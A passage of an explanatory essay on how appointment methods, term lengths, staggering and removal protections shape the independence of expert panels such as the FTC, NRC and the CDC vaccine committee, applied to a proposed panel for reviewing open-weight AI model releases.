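# Appointment, tenure and removal protections for independent expert panels, and their use for AI release reviewers

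## How outside pressure reaches an expert panel

An expert panel is a group of specialists who rule or advise on a question that interested parties should not settle alone. Governments use such panels to license nuclear reactors, recommend vaccines and set interest rates, and Meta, which owns Facebook, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. Somebody loses money or votes when a panel rules. Most panels therefore have rules about who chooses the members, how long they serve and who may dismiss them, and a member's freedom to give an unwelcome answer depends heavily on those rules.

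At present, the developer, the company that built a powerful AI model, decides whether to publish its weights. Developers make that choice without shared standards, according to *Can open weight models ever be safe*, an analysis by the European think tank CFG, and their testing is thin. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation approaches they checked for, and most met none. A release panel would instead have a group of outside experts judge whether an AI model, and in particular its weights, may be released.

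### Why an open-weight decision draws pressure

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Leading American developers mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for abuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Open weights are published for anyone to download. The developer can then no longer see what people do with the model, and users can remove its safeguards.

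*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible decisions about a model. Full release is for models whose risk stays acceptable even after their safeguards are deliberately removed. Restricted or staged release could mean giving vetted researchers access while the weights stay private. Suspension is for models that cross a red line, for instance on biological weapons or cyberattacks. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights itself and so has a stake in where the lines are drawn. Still, a release panel would choose among much the same options. Z.AI used a staged release for its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Security partners tested the model first, other users then got access over the internet, and Z.AI released the weights last.

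Unlike most licensing decisions, a decision to release an open model cannot be reversed once the model is out, whereas a developer can open a closed model at any time. If a model already in circulation turns out to fit Tse and colleagues' worst category, everyone else can only prepare for the consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, even when each one looked acceptable at the time. This asymmetry favors people pressing for publication, because a refused application can return to the panel the next month with a new minister or a better lobbyist behind it. Opponents have to win every time, since a single approval is enough for an irreversible release.

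Companies have a lot of money at stake in a panel's decision on an open-weight release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, now face cheaper competitors that customers can run and modify themselves, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Meta publishes some of its models, and CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* describes its strategic interest as making AI capabilities a cheap commodity, which undercuts closed rivals. Refusing a release could therefore ruin one company's strategy, while approving it could reduce another's sales. The leading open-weight models are also capable enough to need careful review. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that they trail the best closed models by only four to seven months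 in cyber capabilities.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which makes them a matter of national politics. Webster notes that Xi Jinping urged both openness and "security and controllability" in a single July 2026 speech. American officials have shown that they will intervene over individual models. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (高, 2026) reports that a US export-control order in June 2026 forced Anthropic to take two of its top models offline, and that OpenAI then limited a launch to trusted partners at the government's request.

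Outside pressure can also push a panel to refuse a release. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, accuses the top AI companies of trying to stop a technology that would empower the public. A panel that refused too readily would please those companies, and its members might find that convenient too.

### What independence is

Independence here means that no credible reward or penalty depends on how a panel member rules. A salary does not compromise a member if she gets it whichever way she votes. Nor does a rule that she loses her seat for taking bribes or skipping meetings, since that penalty does not depend on the content of her rulings. A threat is credible when she believes that somebody has both the power and the will to carry it out, even if nobody has voiced it. Independence is also relative to a particular party, so a member may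 have nothing to fear from the developer but a great deal to fear from the minister.

People often confuse independence with expertise, impartiality and legal authority. Expertise is knowing enough to judge the model, and the best virologist in the country can have it while holding her seat at a politician's pleasure. Impartiality is an attitude. A member with an unbreakable ten-year term may have decided long ago that all weights should be public, and no tenure rule will change that. Legal authority is the power to make a ruling binding, and an advisory committee without it may be free from pressure but still be ignored. Rebecca Slaughter, whom President Trump fired from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, said that independence lets a commission decide "on the merits, about the facts", in an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme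 Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Tenure rules can secure only independence, which is one of the conditions for deciding that way.

Slaughter's case shows that a member can be independent in law but not in practice. Members are least protected when they can be removed at will, meaning at any time and for any reason or none. The usual remedy is for-cause protection, a rule that a member may be dismissed before the term ends only on listed grounds. FTC commissioners had seven-year terms and could be removed only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Chief Justice John Roberts recounts in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Trump dismissed Slaughter and a colleague in March 2025 without alleging any of those failings, and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The protection was still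 in the statute when she lost her seat, and the Supreme Court did not hold it unconstitutional until June 2026.

A panel can also be more independent in practice than its formal protections suggest. A minister with an unlimited power to dismiss members may never use it, because the scandal would be too damaging, and members may come to rely on that restraint. Their independence is real, but they could lose it if the next minister is less restrained.

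### Where a politician or a developer can act

Outsiders can influence panel members at six points, of which selection is the least visible. The appointing authority, the person or body with the legal power to put members on the panel, controls selection. An authority that picks people who already agree with it does not need to threaten them later. If the developer is the appointing authority, it chooses who reviews its own releases.

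The possibility of reappointment puts pressure on sitting members. A member who wants a second term has to stay on good terms with whoever grants it, and the pressure grows as her first term runs out, even if nobody can lawfully dismiss her before it ends.

Dismissal is a more direct form of pressure, and it also affects the members who remain. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the five-member body that licenses civil reactors in the United States, is a useful comparison because *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) counts its accident-prevention requirements among the existing templates for licensing AI models. In 2025 Trump fired one of the NRC's members, Christopher Hanson. Democrats called the firing illegal, while Republicans said Hanson had dragged out reactor approvals, according to E&E News' *NRC nominee vows to promote safety, independence*. At the confirmation hearing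 for Hanson's replacement, Ho Nieh, Senator Ed Markey said the administration would fire commissioners it saw "focusing too much on safety". Nieh took the seat knowing both Markey's warning and the Republicans' explanation for the firing.

Outsiders can put pressure on a panel through its members' pay or through its budget. Cutting a member's fee after an awkward ruling is the more obvious method. But the budget pays for the staff who do the testing, and a release panel that lost its engineers would have to take the developer's test results on trust. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (2026), the record of a May 2026 hearing of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, describes a proposed cut of nearly $80 million, and 510 departures in sixteen months against 59 new hires. The committee's chair and Nieh, by then the NRC's chairman, attributed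 much of the saving to efficiencies that Congress had asked for, so the figures do not prove that anybody was punishing the commission. They do show how much an expert body's capacity depends on other people's decisions.

Developers can use the prospect of later employment to influence a panel more easily than politicians can, because few people can judge a frontier model and developers hire from among them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's frontier AI law into effect, lists eighteen writers and advisers. By publication, one had moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. There is no sign that either move influenced the report. But a panel member who would like a similar job knows that potential employers will read her rulings, and that can influence her even if no one makes her an offer.

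The last point of pressure is the panel's survival. A legislature or founder can abolish the panel, or keep it but take away the cases that cause trouble. Something close to this happened in August 2026, when the White House settled a voluntary scheme under which companies show powerful models to the government before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the scheme would exclude open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. MacCarthy opposes the exemption, and the campaigners had respectable arguments about competition. Still, the exemption removed any need to pressure reviewers about open models, because those models would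 not come before them.

Who holds which lever depends largely on who set up the panel. For a public panel, politicians usually control appointment, dismissal and budget, so a developer has to use job offers or lobby the politicians. If a developer founds and funds the panel, it may hold all six levers at first.

### How a ruling softens when nobody is dismissed

Suppose a five-member release panel must refuse publication if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that a model's weights would seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Brandt, a virologist on the panel, studies a new model's test results and estimates the chance at 8 per cent. She knows that a competent colleague could reach any figure from 3 to 12 per cent using the same results. She also knows that the minister who appointed her can remove her at will and that he praised the model as a national achievement in a speech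 last week. Nobody calls her, but she goes back to the results, gives more weight to two reassuring experiments, lowers her estimate to 4 per cent and votes to publish after a sixty-day delay. The motion passes by three votes to two without the minister dismissing anyone, and the minutes record an ordinary scientific judgement.

This is the anticipation effect, in which a member changes a ruling because she expects a penalty, so nobody has to impose one. Release decisions are unusually open to it. As Tse and colleagues stress, estimates of the risk that remains after release are less certain for open-weight models than for models behind a company's servers. Brandt's move from 8 to 4 per cent is well within that uncertainty, and she may not notice that she has made it. The sixty-day delay also makes the move easier, since it lets her feel that she has held out for something. For-cause protection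 would make her more secure, because an estimate of 8 per cent is not neglect of duty, but it would help less if her term ended in the spring and the same minister decided on renewals.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the nearest thing to a real case. At a Senate hearing in 2025, its then chairman, David Wright, confirmed that an administration official had told the NRC it would be expected to "rubber-stamp" reactors already approved by the Departments of Energy or Defense, according to E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*. Senator Adam Schiff asked Commissioner Matthew Marzano whether he could be fired for voting that a design was unsafe. Marzano called it "a possibility", according to the transcript published by Capitol Releases, but said the commission would not license an unsafe reactor. Another commissioner, Bradley Crowell, said he thought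 he could be fired "on any given day".

Both men were Democratic appointees under a Republican president and had some reason to emphasize the point. Yet Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reported Wright himself as saying in 2026 that commissioners weigh their words "for fear of being fired". The testimony is good evidence that members of an expert safety body took the threat of dismissal seriously. It does not show that any reactor ruling changed as a result, and it is hard to see how testimony could, since a softened ruling and an honest one look the same on paper. Counting dismissals to measure independence has the same problem, because ten years without one may mean that members are free or that they have learned to avoid what would get them fired.

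A longstanding objection to stronger protections is that experts whom nobody can dismiss may grow slow, careless or partisan, and that voters cannot correct them. The Supreme Court majority in Slaughter's case quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Can a panel's rules protect members from being punished for unwelcome rulings while still holding them accountable for neglect, delay and plain error?

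## Choosing the members

Protection against dismissal does little good unless the members are well chosen. If a minister fills a release panel with experts who already want every model released, for-cause protection only makes them harder to remove.

### From the vacancy to the appointment

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. For decades, choosing its members took about two years. Judge Brian Murphy, a federal trial judge in Boston, described the procedure in an order of 16 March 2026, which government lawyers later attached to Woodward and Zorn's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026). Officials first called for candidates, writing to academic centers, the committee's past and present members and thirty organisations that work with it. Applicants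 sent a curriculum vitae, letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms. A steering committee screened them in depth, checked the mix of specialties and recommended a shortlist. The health secretary then made the appointments.

An official who wants a particular outcome can manipulate any of these steps. She can announce the vacancy only to friends, or write the eligibility rules to fit one candidate and shut out another. A shortlist with only one serious candidate leaves the appointing authority little choice. An authority that dislikes the list can leave the seat empty until it gets one it prefers, unless the law sets a deadline. A rushed appointment can also leave outsiders too little time to look into the candidates.

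For some bodies, the last step is confirmation by a legislature. The Senate must confirm the president's nominees to the FTC and the NRC, usually after a public hearing. It does not vote on vaccine advisers, but it does vote on the health secretary, who appoints them. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now health secretary, promised senators at his confirmation hearing that he would not alter the vaccine committee, according to *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota. He replaced the whole committee within months. A hearing can bring out a nominee's views, but promises made there are not legally binding.

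### Who can pack a panel and who can block a name

Packing a panel means filling enough seats with sympathetic people to decide its votes, and blocking means keeping a particular person off it. Common appointment methods give these powers to different people.

| Method | Who can pack the panel | Who can block a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Single appointing authority | The authority, alone | The authority, alone |
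| Seats split among several authorities | Authorities that together fill a majority of seats | Each authority, for its own seats only |
| Binding shortlist from scientific bodies | The listing bodies, if they list only like-minded people | The listing bodies by omission, the authority by picking someone else |
| Legislative confirmation | The authority and a legislative majority acting together | The majority, or the leaders who control its timetable |
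| Co-option (sitting members choose) | The sitting majority | The sitting majority |
| Draw from a qualified pool | Whoever sets the conditions for entering the pool | The same person, by disqualifying the candidate before the draw |

When a single authority appoints a panel, voters know whom to blame if the panel is bad. The European Commission chooses its scientific panel on AI this way. The method gives no protection against the appointing authority.

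A panel is harder to pack when several authorities each appoint some of its members. Italy's Constitutional Court has fifteen judges, and parliament, the president and the senior courts choose five each, so none of them can fill a majority. Dividing appointments helps only if the authorities are independent of each other. A science minister and a technology minister in the same cabinet answer to one prime minister, so giving each of them two seats on an AI release panel would add very little protection.

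Under US pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must consult a scientific panel of seven, whom the agency's head must choose from a shortlist of six nominees from the National Institutes of Health and six from the National Science Foundation. This prevents the head of the EPA from appointing a friend whom neither body has nominated, but the president appoints the leaders of both bodies. According to Murphy's order, the director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, was one of three officials who recommended a sharp cut in the childhood vaccine schedule in January 2026, and he soon also became acting head of the CDC. A shortlist is a safer check when it comes from an academy whose members elect their own officers.

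Legislative confirmation checks the executive most strongly when the executive's opponents control the legislature, but it may then cause deadlock. A supermajority rule gives the opposition a say even when it lacks a majority, with the same risk of deadlock. Italy's parliament can elect a constitutional judge only with the votes of at least three-fifths of its members, and it has left seats empty for more than a year.

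Co-option, in which members choose their successors, keeps ministers and lobbyists out of the selection. Meta's Oversight Board uses a modified form of it. But members tend to choose people like themselves, so whoever picked the first group keeps some influence for a long time.

A random draw looks like the hardest selection method to manipulate, but whoever decides who is eligible can still skew the result. The trade agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom provides for a draw when a party fails to name its arbitrator. Suppose forty people qualify for a five-seat release panel, and ten of them would approve almost anything. A minister with a free choice can fill all five seats from those ten, while a random draw gives them a majority only about 9 per cent of the time. If the minister first writes an eligibility rule that disqualifies fifteen of the other thirty, the pool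 shrinks to twenty-five and a fair draw gives the ten a majority about 30 per cent of the time.

A method of choosing members works well only if the people who run its earlier steps are independent. A shortlist or a random draw is worth using for an AI release panel if the minister who appoints the members cannot also decide who qualifies.

### What fair balance requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that advise the executive branch of the United States government. An agency must keep a committee's membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do. The agency must also guard against inappropriate influence on the committee's advice from special interests or the appointing authority.

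In practice the law leaves agencies a lot of room, although on a quick reading it seems to forbid packing. It does not say which points of view count or how many seats each should have. Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce it. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to judge the balance of some trade committees because it could find no usable standard. The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, took the opposite view in a 2020 case about the EPA, though it accepted that an agency can balance a committee in many different ways.

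Agencies also write much of the detail themselves. Until December 2025, federal regulations required each committee to have a membership balance plan, which set out the expertise the committee needed and how officials would look for candidates. The vaccine committee still had its plan when Murphy judged it, but new committees don't have to write one.

The act's most serious gap for a release panel is that it applies only to advice. Its regulations exempt committees that mainly make or carry out government decisions. In the vaccine case both sides agreed that the act applied, and the medical organisations that brought the suit argued that a vaccine recommendation takes effect only when the CDC's director adopts it. A release panel that could forbid publication would probably fall outside the act, so the statute creating it would need its own balance rule. The act would protect a panel that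 only advised a minister, but such a panel would have much less power.

### Seventeen dismissals and thirteen suspended appointments

On 9 June 2025 Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all seventeen members of the vaccine committee. His department complained that the Biden administration had appointed thirteen of them in 2024, and that the new administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. The complaint is partly fair, because an outgoing government can pack a panel too. But fixed terms always make a new government wait to fill seats, and the dismissals removed that wait for every seat at once.

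Kennedy announced the first replacements two days later and added others in September 2025 and January 2026. Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) points out that the first search took less than four months, even on a generous estimate. The department published no official notice inviting candidates. The new committee soon voted to weaken the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and the hepatitis B dose given to newborns. It also voted against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal.

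The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups were already suing over vaccine policy and added a challenge to the new membership. In his March 2026 order, Murphy found that they would probably win. He looked at the thirteen members whose appointments the groups had challenged and assumed that the two newest members were qualified. Even so, he counted only six of the fifteen with meaningful experience of vaccines. He found none for another six, including a pediatric cardiologist, a psychiatrist and an emergency physician with forty years of practice.

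The remaining three were harder to judge. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management at MIT, had published two papers on vaccines, both in 2025. Robert Malone had worked on early mRNA technology, but about thirty years ago. Catherine Stein was an epidemiologist with 115 publications and two decades of research on tuberculosis and other infectious diseases, but Murphy saw no evidence that her expertise extended to vaccines. He admitted that better evidence might exist, since the government had given him little beyond the short biographies on the committee's website. Still, it is awkward for a judge to decide whether an infectious-disease epidemiologist knows enough about vaccines. A court reviewing a release panel would have the same difficulty with, say, a professor of machine learning who had never tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

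Murphy stayed thirteen appointments, suspending them while the case continues. He did not suspend the two newest members, whom Kennedy had appointed in late February, after the medical groups filed their motion. He had criticized only nine of the thirteen individually, though press accounts sometimes imply that he found all of them unqualified. He suspended the other four because, in his view, the selection process had "tainted" the whole committee. The government had asked him to suspend only as many members as balance required, but he refused because he would then have been choosing the committee himself, by veto. He also refused the medical groups' request to forbid meetings, but with two members left the committee had no quorum and could not meet. He also suspended the new committee's votes and the January 2026 cut in the childhood schedule, which the CDC had made without consulting the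 committee.

The order did not help the seventeen people Kennedy had dismissed. They were not the plaintiffs, and whoever appoints members of a federal advisory committee can dismiss them at will unless a statute or the committee's founding document provides otherwise. Murphy examined who had replaced them and how Kennedy had chosen the replacements. Even if Kennedy lost the case completely, the old members would still be out, and he could fill their seats again through a more careful search.

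Murphy also left open whether Kennedy had exerted inappropriate influence over the committee, because the members' lack of expertise was enough to decide the motion. The order is therefore a weaker precedent against packing than it first appears. If Kennedy had spent two years recruiting well-published vaccine researchers who agreed with him, the same reasoning would hardly have applied to them.

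The secretary can also change the standard of expertise. Murphy judged the appointees by the committee's charter, which Kennedy had signed. In June 2026 the department issued a new charter that redefined the members' qualifications. A spokeswoman told CIDRAP that the changes clarified the committee's role and improved transparency, while the pediatricians' lawyer, Richard Hughes, called them "just an attempt to make things look better on paper".

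The government has appealed only the suspension of the thirteen appointments. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants*, argue that appointing someone to a committee is not an official action of the kind a court can review. They add that the appointments injured nobody, because any money doctors lost resulted from the CDC director's adoption of a recommendation he was free to reject. On this view, plaintiffs can still enforce the legal requirement of fair balance, but only by challenging a written rule that excludes a class of people or a later decision that relies on an unbalanced committee.

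This argument is reasonable for vaccines, where a court can suspend a bad recommendation and restore the old schedule, as Murphy did. It would be a poor rule for open weights, because the later decision would be the release itself, and people all over the world would have copies of the model by the time a court found the panel unbalanced.

Woodward and Zorn also object that the order puts a government committee under a judge's supervision. They quote an interview in which the medical groups' lawyer said of any further appointments, "you can rest assured that we will act". When the government asked in June for a faster appeal, the groups replied that the department had stalled for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. The filings listed in Georgetown Litigation Tracker's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al* give them some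 support, since the government took six weeks to appeal and another six to ask for a quick hearing.

Three First Circuit judges heard the appeal on 6 October 2026, and some sounded doubtful about the order. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) quotes the chief judge, David Barron, as saying, "It's hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address." Barron also said the order did not explain what authorized the lower-court judge to block the appointees. Andrew Pincus, representing the medical groups, said the suspension was important for protecting public health.

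The First Circuit does not appear to have ruled since. The committee had cancelled two meetings by the time of the hearing, and *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) had described decision-making as stalled. In November, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) quoted former CDC director Rochelle Walensky on the unresolved questions, including an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak. The magazine belongs to one of the medical societies suing Kennedy, but the government describes the paralysis in much the same terms. The department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December.

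### Rules that keep people out

Officials can use eligibility rules to pack a panel without naming the people they favor. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in such grants over three years, and that they should choose between the grants and their committee seats.

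The worry was reasonable, because a scientist whose laboratory depends on an agency's grants may hesitate to contradict the agency. But the EPA awards many of its grants by competitive peer review, so the rule mainly affected scientists whom their peers had already judged to be good. It did not bar scientists who worked for the industries the EPA regulates or took research money from them. A rule meant to protect the committees' independence could therefore remove independent academics and keep industry consultants.

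Several groups of scientists sued. Two trial courts threw out their cases, but in 2020 the challengers won three times. A federal judge in New York struck down the bar because the EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier practice, and the agency did not appeal. The First Circuit revived a suit by the Union of Concerned Scientists, holding that courts could enforce both the fair-balance requirement and the ban on inappropriate influence. In April the federal appeals court in Washington held that the directive was arbitrary because the EPA had barely addressed federal ethics rules that had long allowed grant recipients to serve.

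The scientists had an advantage that the pediatricians lack, because Pruitt had put the exclusion in one written document that applied to everybody. Woodward and Zorn rely on this difference when they argue that Kennedy's separate appointments are beyond review. An official who had studied both cases would turn down grant recipients one at a time instead of issuing a directive. The scientists also won more than two years after the exclusion took effect, and by then Pruitt and his successor had appointed many new members.

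Kennedy's department used similar language in August 2025, when it removed medical societies from the working groups that review evidence for the vaccine committee, describing them as "special interest groups". Pediatricians do have an interest in vaccine policy, but they also give a large share of the vaccines and know a good deal about them.

### Reviewers with ties to developers

This problem would be acute for a release panel, because most people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at a developer or under contract to one. A developer may have paid Brandt, the virologist in the earlier example, to spend a summer testing an unreleased model for biological risk. A rule against anyone who has ever taken a developer's money would exclude her and many of the few other virologists who have done such work.

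Current employees and contractors should be excluded, since no promise of fairness can offset their dependence on pay that the developer can stop. For former employees, the usual compromise is a waiting period, but in AI this can conflict with the need for expertise. Murphy thought thirty-year-old research was too old to count, and knowledge of frontier models goes out of date much faster. Requiring recent experience while forbidding recent employment may leave almost no candidates except people from the developers' competitors and the government.

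Recusal lets a member keep her seat but sit out particular cases. It works well when a conflict comes from specific past work. A reviewer who helped build a model's safeguards should not judge whether they are adequate, but she can still judge other companies' models. However, recusal leaves fewer members to vote. If a five-member panel has a quorum of three, and three members are recused because they once worked for the same large developer, the panel cannot rule on that developer's models unless it has substitutes.

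Recusal does almost nothing to solve conflicts of interest from share ownership. Suppose a member owns stock in a company that sells access to a closed model, and the panel is reviewing a rival's open-weight model. She has no tie to the applicant, so a narrow recusal rule lets her vote, even though a refusal would keep a free competitor off the market and could make her richer. If she instead owned shares in Nvidia, which wants more people running open models on its chips, she would have a financial reason to vote for approval. A member who holds equity in any of these companies has a stake in nearly every open-weight case, and withdrawing from all of them would leave her with almost no cases to review.

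A member who holds equity in a developer should therefore sell it before she takes part. This is hard when the developer is a private company, because former employees often need its permission to sell or must wait for a sale that it organizes. The developer may then decide when a reviewer becomes eligible. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had used its control over equity against departing staff, threatening them with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Tax is another obstacle, because federal law lets full-time officials defer tax on shares they must sell to avoid a conflict but does not extend this to part-time advisers. A release panel that wanted former engineers would have to give them time to sell and perhaps cover some of the cost. Even a member who has sold everything may still hope to return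 to her old employer.

Who applies these rules matters as much as how they are worded. US criminal law forbids federal advisers to take part in matters that affect their own finances, but the official responsible for appointing an advisory committee member can grant a waiver when the need for the member's services outweighs the conflict. That official could grant a waiver to a friendly candidate who owns shares and refuse one to a critic with the same holdings. An ethics officer whom the minister cannot dismiss would be a safer judge, especially if she had to publish each waiver and refusal with reasons. The rules should also treat money from developers, governments and campaign groups alike, so that nobody can bar one kind of funding and ignore the rest, as Pruitt did.

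## Term length, staggering and reappointment

Panel members finish their terms, resign or die, and whoever is in power at the time picks their successors. A government that cannot dismiss members may still take over even a well-chosen panel by waiting for seats to open and filling them.

### The arithmetic of waiting

If all terms end on the same day, the government in office that day chooses the whole panel. Staggered terms end on different dates, so only some seats fall vacant at once. If each term lasts T years and the end dates are evenly spread, a fraction 1/T of the seats falls vacant each year, and a government in office for t years (t ≤ T) fills a share t/T of the seats. That share is below half only if T is greater than 2t, so terms must last more than eight years for a government with four years in power to fill fewer than half the seats.

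A government in office for four years appoints six members of a nine-member panel if their terms are six years long and evenly staggered. With nine-year terms, it appoints four, one short of a majority.

Members also leave early, because of illness, a better offer or a quarrel. Let d be the fraction who do so each year. An earlier government's appointee still holds a seat after t years only if the term has not run out, which is true of a share 1 − t/T of the seats, and if she has also stayed through all t years, which has a probability of (1 − d)^t. Multiplying the two gives the share that the new authority has not filled. The share it can expect to have filled is the rest:

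1 − (1 − t/T)(1 − d)^t

If terms last nine years and 10 per cent of members leave early each year, a government can expect to fill 1 − (5/9)(0.9)^4, or about 0.64, of the seats in four years. That is 5.7 of the nine seats, almost as many as the six it would fill if terms lasted six years and nobody left early.

Two American bodies differ in both size and term length. The law published on the Federal Reserve's website gives the US central bank seven governors with fourteen-year terms. The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms (FTC, 2018).

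| Body | Seats | Term in years | Average seats filled in four years, by expiry alone | The same, if 10% also leave early each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel with short terms | 9 | 6 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Panel with longer terms | 9 | 9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Federal Reserve | 7 | 14 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| FTC | 5 | 7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The nine-year panel is less safe than averages suggest. The government gets four seats by expiry and needs one more for a majority. If each of the other five members has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that at least one leaves within four years is about 88 per cent. At that rate, terms would have to last about seventeen years to keep the government's average share of seats below half. If more than about 16 per cent leave each year, no term length would keep it below half.

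A government that stays in power for two four-year terms fills eight of the nine seats on a panel with staggered nine-year terms, and four of the seven on the Federal Reserve Board, even if no member leaves early. Congress lengthened the governors' terms from ten years to twelve in 1933 and to fourteen in 1935, according to notes in the U.S. Code, but a two-term president can still appoint a majority.

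The formula counts appointees, but an appointee may make decisions that the person who chose her dislikes. For example, Trump made Jerome Powell chair of the Federal Reserve in 2018 and then attacked Powell's decisions for years.

It also leaves out the government that creates the panel. Suppose that government appoints all nine members, with first terms of one, two, three and so on up to nine years, so that one seat opens each year. During its four years it replaces four of its own appointees, and its appointees still hold all nine seats. The next government fills four seats in its four years, so the first government's appointees keep a majority throughout. Staggering can therefore protect a packed panel just as well as a fair one, and a law that sets up a release panel needs to divide the first appointments among several authorities.

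### When a seat falls vacant early

The FTC has often lost members before their terms ended. In its chart, the fourteen commissioners who left between 2001 and early 2017 had served just under six years on average. By January 2018 only two of the five seats were filled, one of them by Terrell McSweeny, whose term had expired. Trump filled all five by the end of that year, whereas expired terms alone would have given him two seats to fill by then.

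FTC commissioners' terms also expire at uneven intervals. One expires in each of five successive years and then none does for two years, so two to four expire during a four-year presidential term. Two expire in the presidential term that began in January 2025, and four will expire in the one that begins in January 2029.

When a member leaves early, her successor may serve a new full term or only the rest of the old one. Suppose a member resigns with one year left of a nine-year term. If her successor serves only the remainder, the current government fills the seat for one year, and whoever is then in office chooses again. A full term would let the current government fill the seat for nine years, so a member who likes the minister could resign a month before an election to let him make that appointment. Giving every successor a full term can also bring the end dates closer together, which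 undoes the staggering.

When a member of the FTC or the Federal Reserve Board leaves early, the replacement serves only the rest of that term. At the Federal Reserve, each new term runs from the date the previous one ended, even if the seat then stays empty for a year, so a president cannot shift the timetable by delaying a nomination.

If members can serve only once, few good candidates will give up a career to serve the last fourteen months of someone else's term. Replacement judges on the European Court of Human Rights used to serve only the rest of their predecessor's term, which was sometimes very short. When the court's member states introduced single terms, they gave every new judge a full nine years, and the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* predicted that the judges' starting dates would spread out over time. That prediction was reasonable for a court with one judge from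 each member state, but on a panel of five, three terms could easily end within months of one another.

The Federal Reserve's rule on reappointment is a compromise. A governor who has served a full term cannot be reappointed, but one who first filled the remainder of someone else's term can then be appointed to a full term. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026) describes filling a remainder first as common. The drawback is that a governor serving a remainder has something to gain from pleasing the president.

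Members can also keep a government from filling their seats by staying. The chair of the Federal Reserve serves a four-year term as chair and a separate, longer term as governor. When Kevin Warsh replaced Powell as chair in 2026, Powell stayed on the board as a governor. Williams (2026), in *Who really controls the Fed board?*, thought this could lead to a kind of power struggle the board had not had in a generation. Even when a seat is vacant, the president may not be able to fill it with an ally. After Democrats won Congress in November, Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, expected the new Senate to block any nominee it considered too close to the administration.

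### Limits on one party's seats

A partisan balance rule caps the number of members from any one party. At the FTC the cap is three of five, so when Trump filled the whole commission in 2018, he had to give two seats to non-Republicans. One went to Rebecca Slaughter, whom he later fired.

A party cap can still leave one party with three of five votes, which is a majority. The cap's main value is that it puts people inside the commission who can read the files and explain publicly why the majority is wrong. But a president can avoid even that by leaving the minority party's seats empty, because the cap only limits how many members one party can have and doesn't require the president to appoint anyone from the other. In June 2026, Democratic senators complained that the White House had nominated no Democrats to open seats at three financial regulators (Sanneh, 2026, *Senate Dems press White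 House to fill vacancies on FDIC, NCUA*).

Party labels can also be misleading. The FTC's chart lists Elizabeth Hanford Dole, a commissioner from 1973 to 1979, as an independent, but she later served in Ronald Reagan's cabinet and became a Republican senator. Her views may have changed, but presidents can also look for someone outside their party who shares their views.

Party membership would be a poor predictor of a reviewer's views on open weights. A release panel could instead cap the number of members who have worked for developers, at perhaps two of five. Officials would disagree about whether short jobs, such as a summer contract, count towards the cap, but it would be based on a difference that matters to the panel's decisions.

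### Members who stay past their terms

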